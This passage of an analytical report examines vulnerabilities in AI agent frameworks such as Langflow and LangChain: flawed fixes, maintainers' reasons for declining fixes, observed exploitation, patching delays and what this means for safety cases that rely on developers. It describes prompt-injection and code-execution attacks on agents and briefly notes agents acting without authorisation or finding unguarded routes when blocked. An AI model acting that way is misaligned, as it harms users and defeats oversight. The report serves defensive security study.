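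Path traversal accounted for 11 of the 24 ineffective fixes and 16 of the 34 repeats. In MLflow, a flaw let attackers delete files outside the intended folder. The fix still decoded some paths wrongly, which led to CVE-2024-1560. A path check can be made reliable, unlike a filter for arbitrary code. Software can work out a file's final location and confirm that it is inside a permitted folder, so the repeats in this group were avoidable.

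Injection accounted for six of the ineffective fixes and nine of the repeats. One case was in a LlamaIndex component that answers questions about data tables by running Python code generated by a model. Like LangChain's developers, its developers tried to fix the problem by rejecting code that contained certain patterns, but an attacker could still run harmful code that avoided those patterns. In another case, one ineffective fix for unchecked model output led to four more CVEs.

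The 8% failure rate is much lower than the 27% that Shen and colleagues found, or even the 18% that remains after leaving out notices and moves. The software probably explains some of the difference, since Wang and colleagues studied fewer agents and more machine-learning tools. In all 24 of their cases, the fix led to another recorded flaw, whereas Shen and colleagues counted a fix as failed if an attacker could still exploit the flaw. The 8% would therefore leave out any bad fix that nobody has reported yet.

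Repeats also inflate advisory counts. PALChain accounts for at least four CVEs, all from the decision to run a model's code without isolating it.

### Why nearly every advisory lists a fixed version

In Costa's check of 2026 advisories, 250 of 261 (96%) listed a fixed version. That seems hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' sample, in which maintainers left 28.1% of flaws unaddressed.

Much of the gap comes from how each study found the flaws it examined. Costa used GitHub-reviewed advisories. Maintainers often publish an advisory when they have a fix to announce, and they have no reason to publish one about a feature they think is working as intended. Shen and colleagues also searched the CVE catalogue and GitHub issues, which include reports that maintainers ignored or rejected.

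Costa's sample also depends heavily on two projects. PraisonAI and Open WebUI supplied 198 of the 261 advisories, and all 198 listed a fixed version. The 11 advisories that listed none came from the other three packages, Langflow, vLLM and MLflow. They make up about 17% of those packages' 63 advisories, which is still lower than 28.1% but much closer to it than the rate for the whole sample.

Maintainers may also have improved. The flaws Shen and colleagues studied date from 2023 to 2025, and the advisories Costa studied date from the first half of 2026. Costa regards the record of PraisonAI and Open WebUI as evidence of active maintenance, which seems fair.

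However, a fixed version in an advisory doesn't prove that the flaw is closed, and Costa didn't test the patches. GitHub's *ghsa-2qmj-7962-cjq8* (2023), the advisory for the first PALChain flaw, lists 0.0.247 as the fixed version. LangChain removed the component from its main package in that release, so the advisory is correct for that package, but the same danger remained in the experimental package.

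Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.236)* (2023) lists 0.0.236 as the first fixed version for the same flaw. Anyone who upgraded only to that version would still have had PALChain installed. A security team that only compared version numbers would have got different answers from the two databases about which versions were affected.

### Why some maintainers decline to fix a flaw

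Shen and colleagues collected maintainers' comments on three flaws that involve running a model's output. The maintainers understood the reports, but each had a different reason for resisting a fix.

CVE-2024-42835 concerned a Langflow component that runs Python code. A developer argued that no security update to the component was worthwhile, because there are too many ways to escape even a sandbox. The developer believed that whoever administers Langflow must know the danger and not let clients run code.

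Attackers sometimes escape from sandboxes, but a sandbox still stops the many who don't know how and adds a step for those who do. By the developer's reasoning, nobody should use any imperfect safeguard. The advice to administrators is sound, but they can follow it only if Langflow lets them control who can use the component.

LlamaIndex's maintainers made a similar argument about text-to-SQL, saying that such a feature will always have exploits and that the developers who build on it must use it safely. This is more reasonable than Langflow's position in one respect, because LlamaIndex's users are programmers who can set up a restricted database account.

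LlamaIndex's fix for the component that queries JSON data through SQLite shows that maintainers can block dangerous actions as well as warn about them. The same protection would take more effort for text-to-SQL, which works with many databases. Making text-to-SQL read-only by default would still prevent much of the damage on databases that support read-only access.

MetaGPT's developers accepted that the report about CVE-2024-23750 was reasonable "in a certain sense", but said there was always a trade-off between security and functionality. MetaGPT writes software and tests it by running it. Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a program that cleans up old files. MetaGPT has to delete files to test that program, so a rule against deletion would make the test impossible.

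This objection is the hardest to answer with a filter, because the same command can be what the user wants or what an attacker wants. Isolation is a better answer, because MetaGPT could test the clean-up program on copies of files in a container, where deleting the wrong ones would do little harm. Software that has to make lasting changes would still face the trade-off.

### Should deployers be responsible?

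The maintainers of all three projects want someone downstream to manage at least part of the risk. There is a good case for this, because a maintainer can't know whether a deployer will connect an agent to a test database or to a hospital's patient records, or whether it will be used by one person on a laptop or by thousands over the internet. Only the deployer can choose the credentials and network settings. The safeguards a bank needs would also be a nuisance to a researcher who runs an agent alone on a spare machine.

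Running code also isn't always a flaw. People don't consider Python insecure for running the programs they give it, and some agent frameworks are similar tools. A clear warning may be safer than a weak filter if the filter leads deployers to think they don't need a sandbox.

Maintainers can also make the deployer's job easier. LangChain's *security policy* recommends running agents in a container, giving them read-only keys and limiting database accounts to the tables they need. A competent deployer can follow this advice without understanding LangChain's internals.

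The weakness of the argument is that many deployers don't secure their systems. Wang and colleagues observe that many frameworks are designed for a secure local environment, but a significant number of users run them on open networks without adequate access controls. Insecure default settings and users' configuration mistakes were the most common deployment problems in Nguyen and colleagues' sample. Shen and colleagues doubt that most users know enough to choose the right settings, and expect many to put convenience first.

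Leaving the same work to every deployer is also inefficient. If a thousand deployers each have to restrict a dangerous feature and 5% forget, 50 installations are open to attack. A maintainer who restricts the feature by default does the work once, and only deployers who need the full feature have to think about the risk.

A maintainer who treats a danger as the deployer's responsibility may also make it harder for deployers to learn about it. An earlier version of LangChain's bounty rules distinguished security vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility" and offered no reward for flaws in the experimental package. Reports about that package would be labelled "interesting or waste of time", so researchers had little reason to examine the riskiest code. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* still excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users, unless the cause is a vulnerability that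 LangChain controls.

Leaving a risk to deployers is most defensible when the dangerous feature is off by default and the maintainer explains what deployers should do before switching it on. PALChain met that standard only after LangChain added the opt-in setting. The CVE Program's rules on default settings make a similar distinction.

A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if it affects only operators who have turned on an optional feature. Costa describes an MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-0545, that let attackers run code without logging in, but only if an operator had enabled job execution and permitted a privileged function. It still received a CVE because the operator had agreed to run jobs, but not to let people who hadn't logged in start them.

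### Few fixes for models and data

Maintainers can change their own code, but developers have fewer options when the problem is in a model or dataset that someone else produced. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 security discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face and counted the problems and solutions in them.

| Where the problem or solution lies | Problems | Solutions | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
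| System and software | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Model | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The last column is a rough guide, because a solution in one row may address a problem in another. In one discussion, for example, developers tightened input checks in the surrounding software to deal with images designed to deceive a model. The counts also include suggestions that developers may never have implemented, so they are weak evidence of whether the solutions worked.

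The solutions for models mostly changed the prompt or filtered the model's output. Users suggested prompt formats that separate the system's text more clearly from the user's, for example, and LangChain's developers added a tool that detects injections and stops the model's output. Nguyen and colleagues consider many of these measures workarounds that leave the underlying weakness in the model. The six solutions for data included removing personal details from medical texts before using them.

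Few downstream developers can retrain a large model, so the shortage of fixes to the model itself isn't surprising. Restricting a model's tools and permissions limits the damage, but it doesn't stop the model from leaking its training data or producing faulty code.

### Can AI tools write the fixes?

If maintainers lack time, AI tools could write patches for them. Ma and colleagues tested five repair tools, each with four models, on their 41 model-dependent flaws and on 75 other flaws in LLM-related software. Two of the tools could handle only Python projects, so they were tested on just 35 of the model-dependent flaws and 50 of the others.

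Each tool received a description of the flaw but no information about the real fix. Its patch had to build correctly, block several variants of the attack and leave the software's normal functions working. The researchers replayed a fixed set of malicious model outputs, so the result didn't depend on whether they could fool a model during the test.

On average, the tools fixed 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws and 36.6% of the others. The results varied widely, and the gap almost disappeared for the best combination of tool and model, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which fixed 22 of the 41 model-dependent flaws (54%) and 42 of the 75 others (56%).

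Ma and colleagues conclude that model-dependent flaws are harder to fix, regardless of other factors. The size of the patches written by humans supports this: the median patch changed 43 lines for model-dependent flaws and 14 for the rest. The statistical evidence is weaker than they suggest. The odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for model-dependent flaws before adjustment, but 22% lower after adjusting for all the other factors together, such as programming language and severity. The paper gives no margin of error for the adjusted figure.

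The most common failure, in about 38% of unsuccessful attempts, was a patch that kept the software working but still allowed at least one form of the attack. In another 21%, the patch stopped the attacks but broke something users needed. Human maintainers face the same two risks. MetaGPT's developers feared that a strict filter would block legitimate work, while PALChain's filter was too loose and left gaps.

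These rates can't be compared directly with the 65% or 73% for human maintainers. The experiment included only flaws that already had a human fix, so it left out flaws that maintainers had found too hard to fix or had declined to fix. Ma and colleagues also kept an attack variant only if the human fix blocked it. The tests therefore couldn't detect a gap in the human fix, and an AI patch with the same gap would have passed.

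Automated repair is also improving quickly. The five tools fixed an average of about 10% of the model-dependent flaws with GPT-4o and about 36% with the newer GPT-5.2-Codex. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the best combination of tool and model cost about $0.51 per successful repair. A maintainer would still have to check the patch, and Ma and colleagues recommend tests that cover both malicious model output and normal use. Such tests could have confirmed that each new PALChain filter in LangChain blocked the known attacks, but they would not have found attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

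## Are published flaws exploited, and do deployers install the fixes?

Most published flaws in AI software have no public record of an attack. Langflow is an exception. Attackers have targeted more than a dozen of its flaws, in one case within a day of the advisory and about four weeks before the fixed version came out. There is much less evidence about how soon deployers install available fixes.

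### What counts as exploitation

An advisory shows only that an attack is possible. A demonstrated exploit shows that someone has made the attack work, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. Observed exploitation means that an attacker has tried it on a system without the owner's permission. Proven damage requires an identifiable victim who lost data, money or control of a machine. News reports often fail to distinguish observed exploitation from proven damage.

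The main public record of observed exploitation is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be listed. Exploitation includes failed attacks and attacks on honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It doesn't include scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing demonstration code. An entry therefore shows that someone tried to use the flaw, but not that the attempt harmed anyone.

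The CVE requirement also excludes some flaws. Costa found that a fifth of AI advisories had no CVE, and the flaws they describe are left out even if attackers exploit them.

US federal agencies must act on the catalogue. CISA (2026) changed the rules on 10 June, and agencies must now fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. According to ExecutiveGov, urgency now depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the attack can be fully automated and how much control the attacker would gain.

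The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes how more than 170 experts helped build an earlier version, a machine-learning model that scores all known vulnerabilities. The fifth version came out on 15 June 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

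A score of 17% is the chance that an attack will happen somewhere, not that a particular deployer will be attacked. Attackers may already have exploited a flaw with a low score. In a 2026 review by the security company Expel, the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-9198 had a score of about 17% even though CISA had already put it in the catalogue.

### Langflow's exploited flaws

Langflow servers attract attackers because they can run code and often hold keys to model providers, cloud accounts and databases. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, published in August 2026 by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited. Only one was known to have been exploited before 2026. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws includes six of the 12. VulnCheck sells data on exploitation and keeps its own list of exploited flaws.

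The table shows when the six entered each list. The fixed versions come mostly from Expel, but its figure for CVE-2026-0770 is doubtful. Expel gives 1.3.0 as the first fixed version, whereas CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow*, a government alert, lists versions up to 1.7.3 as affected. A deployer who relied on Expel's figure could have stayed on a vulnerable version.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | First fixed version | VulnCheck's list | CISA's catalogue | Gap |
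|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without logging in | 1.3.0 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Act through a logged-in user's browser | 1.7.0 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Run code without logging in | Later than 1.7.3 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without logging in | 1.9.0 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
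| CVE-2026-55255 | Run another user's workflow | 1.9.2 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Run code without logging in | 1.10.1 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

CISA listed CVE-2026-0770 five months after VulnCheck did, so a security team that waited for CISA would have acted that much later. VulnCheck may accept weaker evidence, so CISA's slowness may not explain the whole gap.

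All six are conventional flaws, and most result from a missing check on who is making the request. That fits the pattern in the advisories, but it is weak evidence that attackers ignore prompt injection. A decoy server records people who connect to it over the internet, so it wouldn't record a stranger who emails hidden instructions to an employee's assistant.

### Twenty hours in March, five months in summer

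CVE-2025-3248 was the first of these flaws to become public, by 7 April 2025 (the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*). VulnCheck listed it as exploited five days later, and CISA gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it. A researcher at the security company Qualys said attackers had already used it to install cryptocurrency miners and open remote connections to servers (SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*).

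Deployers had far less time to patch CVE-2026-33017. Langflow's maintainers published the advisory on the evening of 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on its honeypots came about 20 hours later, although nobody had published a working exploit on GitHub. Sysdig thinks the attackers worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable part of the software and explained how the flaw worked. Sysdig set up these honeypots only after the advisory appeared, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

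Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. It believes four of them probably belonged to one operator, and the other two shared a server, so there may have been only two attackers.

Installing updates faster wouldn't have helped for the first four weeks after the advisory, because the fix was in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April. Until then, a careful deployer had to block access to the vulnerable feature or take the server off the internet. The advisory seems to have helped attackers before most deployers had a fixed version to install, though maintainers can't always delay an advisory until the release is ready, particularly if attackers already know about the flaw.

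Attackers were much slower to exploit CVE-2026-33497, which lets them read files without logging in. Its advisory came out on 20 March, and someone added the flaw to a popular scanning tool in July. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' machines, began looking for matching requests only on 3 August and saw the first on 19 August. VulnCheck had already listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August, so the first attack was earlier than CrowdSec's data suggest.

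By the end of August, CrowdSec had counted 275 addresses sending these requests. Of the 251 addresses it had details for, 157 were in Amazon's Dublin data centres, so a few people renting many machines could account for most of the activity. Version 1.7.1 had fixed the flaw, so the attack would have worked only on servers whose deployers were months behind on updates.

Langflow's maintainers caused some of the delays. The Stack reports that they took six months to acknowledge and fix CVE-2026-5027, which VulnCheck saw attackers use in June. The maintainers learned of another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, in July 2025, and it became public in January 2026, before a fix was available. By the end of August, VulnCheck had recorded more than 360 attempts to exploit it (SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*).

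In October, the fix came before the disclosure. Langflow released version 1.13.0 on 22 October, and its owner, IBM, published a bulletin about two critical flaws six days later. By 30 October, neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). But a module for Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already demonstrated one of them.

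### Why attackers preferred the less severe flaw

Severity scores did not predict which of two Langflow flaws one attacker tried more often. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who used both flaws on the same server in one week. The attacker sent only two requests for CVE-2026-55255, which had a CVSS score of 9.9, but made repeated attempts with CVE-2026-33017, which had a score of 9.3.

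To exploit the 9.9 flaw, an attacker must get past the login and find the identifier of someone else's workflow. The 9.3 flaw requires only a network connection, and on an ordinary server it gives the attacker everything the 9.9 flaw would. Clark, who works for Sysdig, argues that the 9.9 flaw matters more on a shared hosting service, where each customer's code runs in its own sandbox but the flaw can reach another customer's workflow.

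The attacker also used the 9.9 flaw to ask the hijacked workflow for its access keys. This request was a prompt to a model, but the attacker could send it because an ownership check was missing. Attackers moved fairly quickly even on this flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) dates the advisory to 19 June, and Clark's team saw the attack on 25 June.

### Did anyone suffer damage?

Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws, all on VulnCheck's decoys, which are real Langflow servers deliberately left vulnerable. Under CISA's definition, these are only attempts because the attacker gets no real victim's information. SecurityWeek reported that the attacks succeeded against "Langflow instances" without saying in that passage that the instances were decoys.

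The decoys show what attackers want. VulnCheck put one online on 12 May 2026 with automatic login switched on, and eight days later an attacker had control of it and then installed a program that collected passwords and keys. Another attacker got into a different decoy through CVE-2025-3248, a year after the fix, and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency and look for more targets.

The same tools would cause real losses on a company's server, and it would be surprising if they hadn't already. But Sysdig and VulnCheck don't name any organisation that lost data or money, and victims have little reason to come forward. Although there is strong evidence of attacks on Langflow, there is little evidence of how much damage they did.

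### Is the threat smaller than the headlines suggest?

Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and examined ten products closely, including Langflow, LangChain, Ollama and Claude. It found evidence of exploitation for 33 CVEs and put the exploited share at 4.2%.

That percentage roughly fits 33 out of the 770 or so CVEs in the ten products, whereas 33 out of all 1,250 would be 2.6%. The 33 also look more like a selection than a full count, because Expel lists exactly three for each of nine products and six for Langflow. VulnCheck's 12 exploited flaws would be about 10% of the 121 Langflow CVEs that Expel tracks.

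The 4.2% is too high in another respect, because Expel accepts demonstration code and EPSS scores as evidence of exploitation, and neither shows that an attack took place. Only nine of the 33 are among the 11 AI flaws that Expel found in CISA's catalogue. Counting only those nine lowers the share to about 1.2%.

Despite these problems, Expel is right that most AI flaws have no public evidence of exploitation, whichever of these counts is used. That is consistent with Langflow accounting for six of the 11 AI entries in the catalogue, which suggests that attackers concentrate on a few products that are easy to reach and worth breaking into. Expel doesn't give a comparable figure for other software, so we can't tell from its figure whether AI products fare better or worse.

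Expel's 4.2% is the share of flaws exploited, not a deployer's chance of being attacked, so Expel goes too far in calling it the "actual AI exploitation risk". If a server has 25 unpatched flaws and attackers use only one, the share is 4%, but they can still take over the server. The share also falls whenever researchers publish flaws that nobody exploits. IBM published 29 more Langflow CVEs on 29 October, which could lower the percentage without making any server safer.

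### How many vulnerable servers are online

Reiter and colleagues say that VulnCheck can see "hundreds" of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, with the most in the United States. They don't give an exact number, explain how they identified the versions or say how many Langflow servers they found in total, so the vulnerable share is unknown. Clark repeats a much larger figure of about 7,000 servers "under attack" through CVE-2026-33017, also without giving a method. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes every server that attackers tried, whether or not it was vulnerable.

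Even a well-documented scan would count some decoys as real servers, because a good decoy looks like a neglected server from the outside. Sysdig placed vulnerable Langflow decoys with several cloud providers, and VulnCheck runs its own. If a scan found 500 vulnerable servers and 100 were decoys, it would overstate the number of real ones by a quarter.

It is harder to judge how much test machines matter. Like the MCP demonstration servers, an abandoned Langflow test server can still matter if, for instance, it holds a working key to a paid model service. CrowdSec observes that Langflow servers often start as internal prototypes and end up with a public address. As with MCP, scans also miss servers on private networks.

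Other products can be exposed in the same way. Expel notes that Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine, has no authentication by default, and that Flowise, another tool for building agents, has historically been open to anyone on the network unless the deployer turned authentication on. Updating such a server may not restrict who can reach it.

### What slows deployers down

Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days for software in general. That is fast enough for a flaw like CVE-2026-33497, but far too slow for one that attackers use within 20 hours. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it has an interest in arguing that patching is too slow, though its honeypot data support the argument in this case. Many organisations never finish patching. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says organisations fully fixed a smaller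 share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38% they fixed the year before.

Langflow's deployers had to update four times between April and October 2026 to get the fixes in versions 1.9.0, 1.9.2, 1.10.1 and 1.13.0 as they came out. Installing the newest release in an older series wasn't always enough. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 but still had the October flaws.

Updates can also break existing deployments. Until 1.13.0, Langflow automatically logged every visitor in as an administrator unless the deployer changed the setting. The new default is much safer, but deployers who relied on automatic login had to prepare a password before upgrading or risk being locked out. According to the documentation, reinstalling Langflow to get back in can permanently delete a user's workflows. A deployer who has been locked out or lost workflows may well put off the next update.

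Some deployers won't know they need a fix. Expel checked whether three widely used vulnerability scanners had published a test for each of the 33 flaws, and found coverage of about 60%. Coverage was complete for Langflow and Ollama but only 33% for Flowise and 22% for Hugging Face's software. These figures are probably too low, because Expel looked at only one family of Tenable's tests and Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers.

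A fix in a framework takes more steps to reach deployers. When LangChain's maintainers fix a component, the developer of each application that uses it has to adopt the new version and release an update, which every deployer then has to install. A company can be running the vulnerable code without knowing that its application contains LangChain.

Installing the fix doesn't always end the danger either. CVE-2026-33497 exposes the secret key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. An attacker who copied the key before the update could still create a valid administrator login afterwards, so CrowdSec tells deployers to replace the key as well.

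## What do the disclosures imply for safety practices that depend on downstream developers?

A model provider shouldn't assume that developers have added a safeguard just because its documentation recommends one. Developers do security work unevenly, and many AI safety practices require similar work, often in the same code. Providers therefore have reason to ask developers for evidence that the safeguards are in place, though this unevenness doesn't prove that they are missing.

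The assumption matters most in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a provider argues that its model is safe partly because users approve risky actions, the argument fails for any application that lets the model take those actions without their approval.

### What providers and regulators leave to developers

A provider can build an approval mechanism, but the application has to ask a person for approval. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the software pauses before running it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, "a person or policy" can then decide, and the developer's application passes on the decision. The mechanism doesn't check that a person was involved. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a tutorial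 for its agent framework, the caller of the agent is likewise "responsible for getting the required input from the user".

Customers also set many of the permissions. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers who run an agent's sandbox themselves responsible for network restrictions, access keys, tool permissions and log retention, and states that Anthropic "does not inspect or verify your sandbox image". Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* presents isolation and narrow permissions as options, on the grounds that a developer with a laptop has different needs from a company that processes customers' data.

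Logging, monitoring and misuse filters are partly the developer's job. In its guide to Computer Use, a tool that lets Gemini models operate a screen, Google tells developers to log the actions the model suggests and those their software carries out. Google's detector for prompt injection in screenshots is off unless the developer turns it on. OpenAI suggests that developers add checks to block disallowed requests before they reach the main model.

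The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of providers. The drafters assumed 5 to 15, according to their accompanying statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

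Providers that sign the Code must report their "assumptions about how the model would be used and integrated into AI systems" and list foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. They must also allow a margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates safeguards, and update their report if changes in how people integrate the model undermine the safety argument.

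The Code therefore treats downstream safeguards as uncertain, but it doesn't expressly require providers to check them. Providers must document only what they know about how software uses their model. They must also tell downstream developers about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but this doesn't oblige the developers to report anything.

### From security to safety

The case for doubting these safeguards has two premises and a conclusion:

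1. Safety practices that depend on downstream developers need the same people, time and incentives as security work.
2. Downstream developers do security work unevenly.
3. A safety case should therefore not assume, without evidence, that these practices are in place.

The second premise is well supported. Most popular agent projects have some safeguards but often leave a route of attack unguarded, and maintainers close fewer than half of reported flaws without further effort from users. Large vendors make some of the same mistakes.

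The first premise holds better for some practices than for others.

| Practice | What the developer or deployer has to do | How the security record applies |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Ask the user and act on the answer | Directly |
| Limited permissions | Choose narrow accounts, folders and network access | Directly |
| Logging | Record what the agent does and keep the records | Directly, but few studies measured it |
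| Monitoring | Watch for signs of trouble | Mostly by analogy |
| Misuse filters | Block or review dangerous requests | By analogy |
| Incident reporting | Tell the provider or a regulator what went wrong | Partly, since companies also leave flaws unpublished |

Security and safety depend on the same approval and permission controls. A confirmation step before an agent deletes files can stop both an injected instruction and a model's own mistake, so an integration without that step lacks both protections.

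Incentives differ more, because they depend on who gets hurt. A shop whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier loses its own money, so it has a good reason to require approval for payments. It has less reason to filter requests that could harm strangers, or to report an incident that would embarrass it. The security record may therefore overstate how well developers will filter misuse and report incidents.

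When some developers omit a safeguard, the effect also depends on which safeguard it is. If 95 of 100 applications block a dangerous kind of request, someone who wants help with it can use one of the other five. An approval step, by contrast, protects an application's users whether or not other applications have one.

### What downstream developers know and do

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the first premise. It draws on interviews with 16 developers who build on pre-trained models, a survey of 86 practitioners about the themes from those interviews, and a classification of 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. The study covers AI software in general, from image recognition to chatbots, and not agents in particular.

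Developers were well aware of the risks. In the survey, 87% rated malicious use of their software as very or extremely important, and 81% said the same of irresponsible or unintended use. Their practices were less consistent. On a scale from 1 (never done) to 4 (a critical priority), security practices scored 3.24, documentation 2.93, and collecting users' feedback about failures 2.86. About 13% never collected such feedback.

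A provider's safety case might rely on developers to filter the model's inputs and outputs and to monitor the model. Only seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned filtering, and seven mentioned monitoring. The survey didn't ask about either, because it left out practices that fewer than half of the interviewees had raised.

The reported obstacles fit the first premise. Most respondents agreed that lack of staff (83%), lack of money and time (74%), lack of monitoring systems (85%), and unclear policies (79%) were challenges. But they agreed with almost everything on the list, and the average scores for the eleven challenges ranged only from 3.72 to 4.26 out of 5, so the survey can't show which obstacle matters most.

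Another reason for caution is that respondents described their own behaviour, and nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. "Security practices" in this study included encrypting data and storing it on the company's own premises, which wouldn't prevent most of the flaws in agent advisories. The gap between 3.24 and 2.86 is also small. It suggests that developers don't give these safety practices more attention than security, but it doesn't suggest that they neglect them.

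Half of the interviewees relied partly on their model, data or service providers to prevent failures. One open-source developer said of people who choose Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". If the provider expects the developer to add a safeguard, and the developer thinks the provider has dealt with the problem, the safeguard may not exist.

### Does the argument survive the objections?

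Maintainers who act on a report typically do so within 11 days, so many have the skill and time to fix a specific fault. But someone has to report the fault first. Few outsiders can see that a company has stopped keeping logs or switched off an approval step, and the CVE catalogue usually excludes such choices. The quick responses are therefore a better reason to test deployments and tell developers the results than to assume that the safeguards work.

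Public code may also be a poor guide to what companies run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners who had deployed systems, suggests that businesses keep fairly tight control of their agents. It found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them.

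That is evidence of human oversight, but it doesn't show that a person must approve a risky action before the agent takes it. An agent could open a payment page, fill in the details and send the money in fewer than ten steps. A later review, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), looked specifically for approval and found it in 15 of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let people configure the agent's scope, and 14 let them specify policies.

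Fifteen of 21 is a lower share than the nine in ten open-source projects with approval or authorisation, though the open-source figure includes controls that never involve a person. These studies weaken the claim that corporate deployments are as uneven as public code, but they don't show that a provider can assume approval is in place.

The last objection is that security failures usually need an attacker, while many safety failures don't. Of the 874 incidents that Gao and colleagues classified, 50.3% involved an unreliable model and 27.7% involved malicious use, with some overlap. An attacker can search thousands of servers for one without a login, but an honest user won't look for one. If a model enters the wrong account number once in 10,000 payments, an application that makes 100 payments a year without approval would make this error about once a century.

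So the harm from accidents depends on how much activity goes through unprotected applications, and a few badly secured ones may do little damage. But some failures aren't random even when there is no attacker. Britain's NCSC issued its August advice after agents had acted without authorisation. An agent that tries another route when one is blocked could find an unguarded one without anyone's help. Uneven controls would then be about as dangerous as they are under attack.

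The objections show that we can't use the security record to estimate how often safety practices fail. The argument still holds without that estimate, because its conclusion is only that the provider should have evidence before relying on those practices.

### Four ways to depend less on developers

Providers, maintainers and governments can respond in several ways, and each deals with a different failure.

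| Response | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults in frameworks | Safeguards that developers never switch on | More setup, and updates that break existing software | Deployers can switch them off |
| Controls run by the provider | Poor configuration and late updates | Less control over infrastructure and data | One flaw can affect every customer |
| Certification or audit | Safeguards that exist but don't work | Fees and delays, hardest on small developers | Software changes after the review |
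| Legal duties | Unreported problems and weak incentives | Staff time for companies and regulators | Problems the company doesn't know about |

Safer defaults would help developers who never thought about a risk. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that LangChain and LlamaIndex let developers attach checks but "ship no built-in safety semantics". This criticism could be self-interested, since *AgentTrust* proposes its own checking layer, but optional safeguards are a recurring problem in the wider evidence too.

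How much a default sandbox slows programs depends on how strict it is. Anthropic rates the performance overhead of its lightweight sandbox as very low. gVisor, a stronger form of isolation, can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. A framework could reasonably turn on lightweight sandboxing for everyone and leave stronger isolation to deployers who handle sensitive data.

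When the provider runs the controls, the customer doesn't have to configure a sandbox. Anthropic offers a hosted service in which it runs both the agent and the sandbox, and recommends it to customers who don't need custom isolation or control of the infrastructure. A hosted service like this could have prevented many of the exposed servers and late updates in the Langflow cases. It would not suit a hospital that must keep records on its own machines, and it can't help people who download a model and run it themselves. Google's chatbot flaw shows that a provider can get isolation wrong for many customers at once.

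The provider also lacks some of the information it would need. It can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved website, but it may not know which of two suppliers the customer meant to pay.

Certification could reveal safeguards that look fine in the documentation but fail in use. Gao and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI risks, and UL 3115, an emerging framework for evaluating AI products, including customer-service applications built on LLMs. They warn that policies and standards are often too general for developers to act on. A certificate would support a safety case only if an assessor had tested the application itself, including each route to a risky action.

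Such certificates would quickly go out of date, because MCP servers often change after a review and a deployer can change a permission in seconds. None of the disclosure studies compares certified agents with uncertified ones, so there is no good evidence yet on whether certification reduces flaws.

### What the law requires now

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses one part of the problem, which is that companies keep quiet about attacks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*:

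| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
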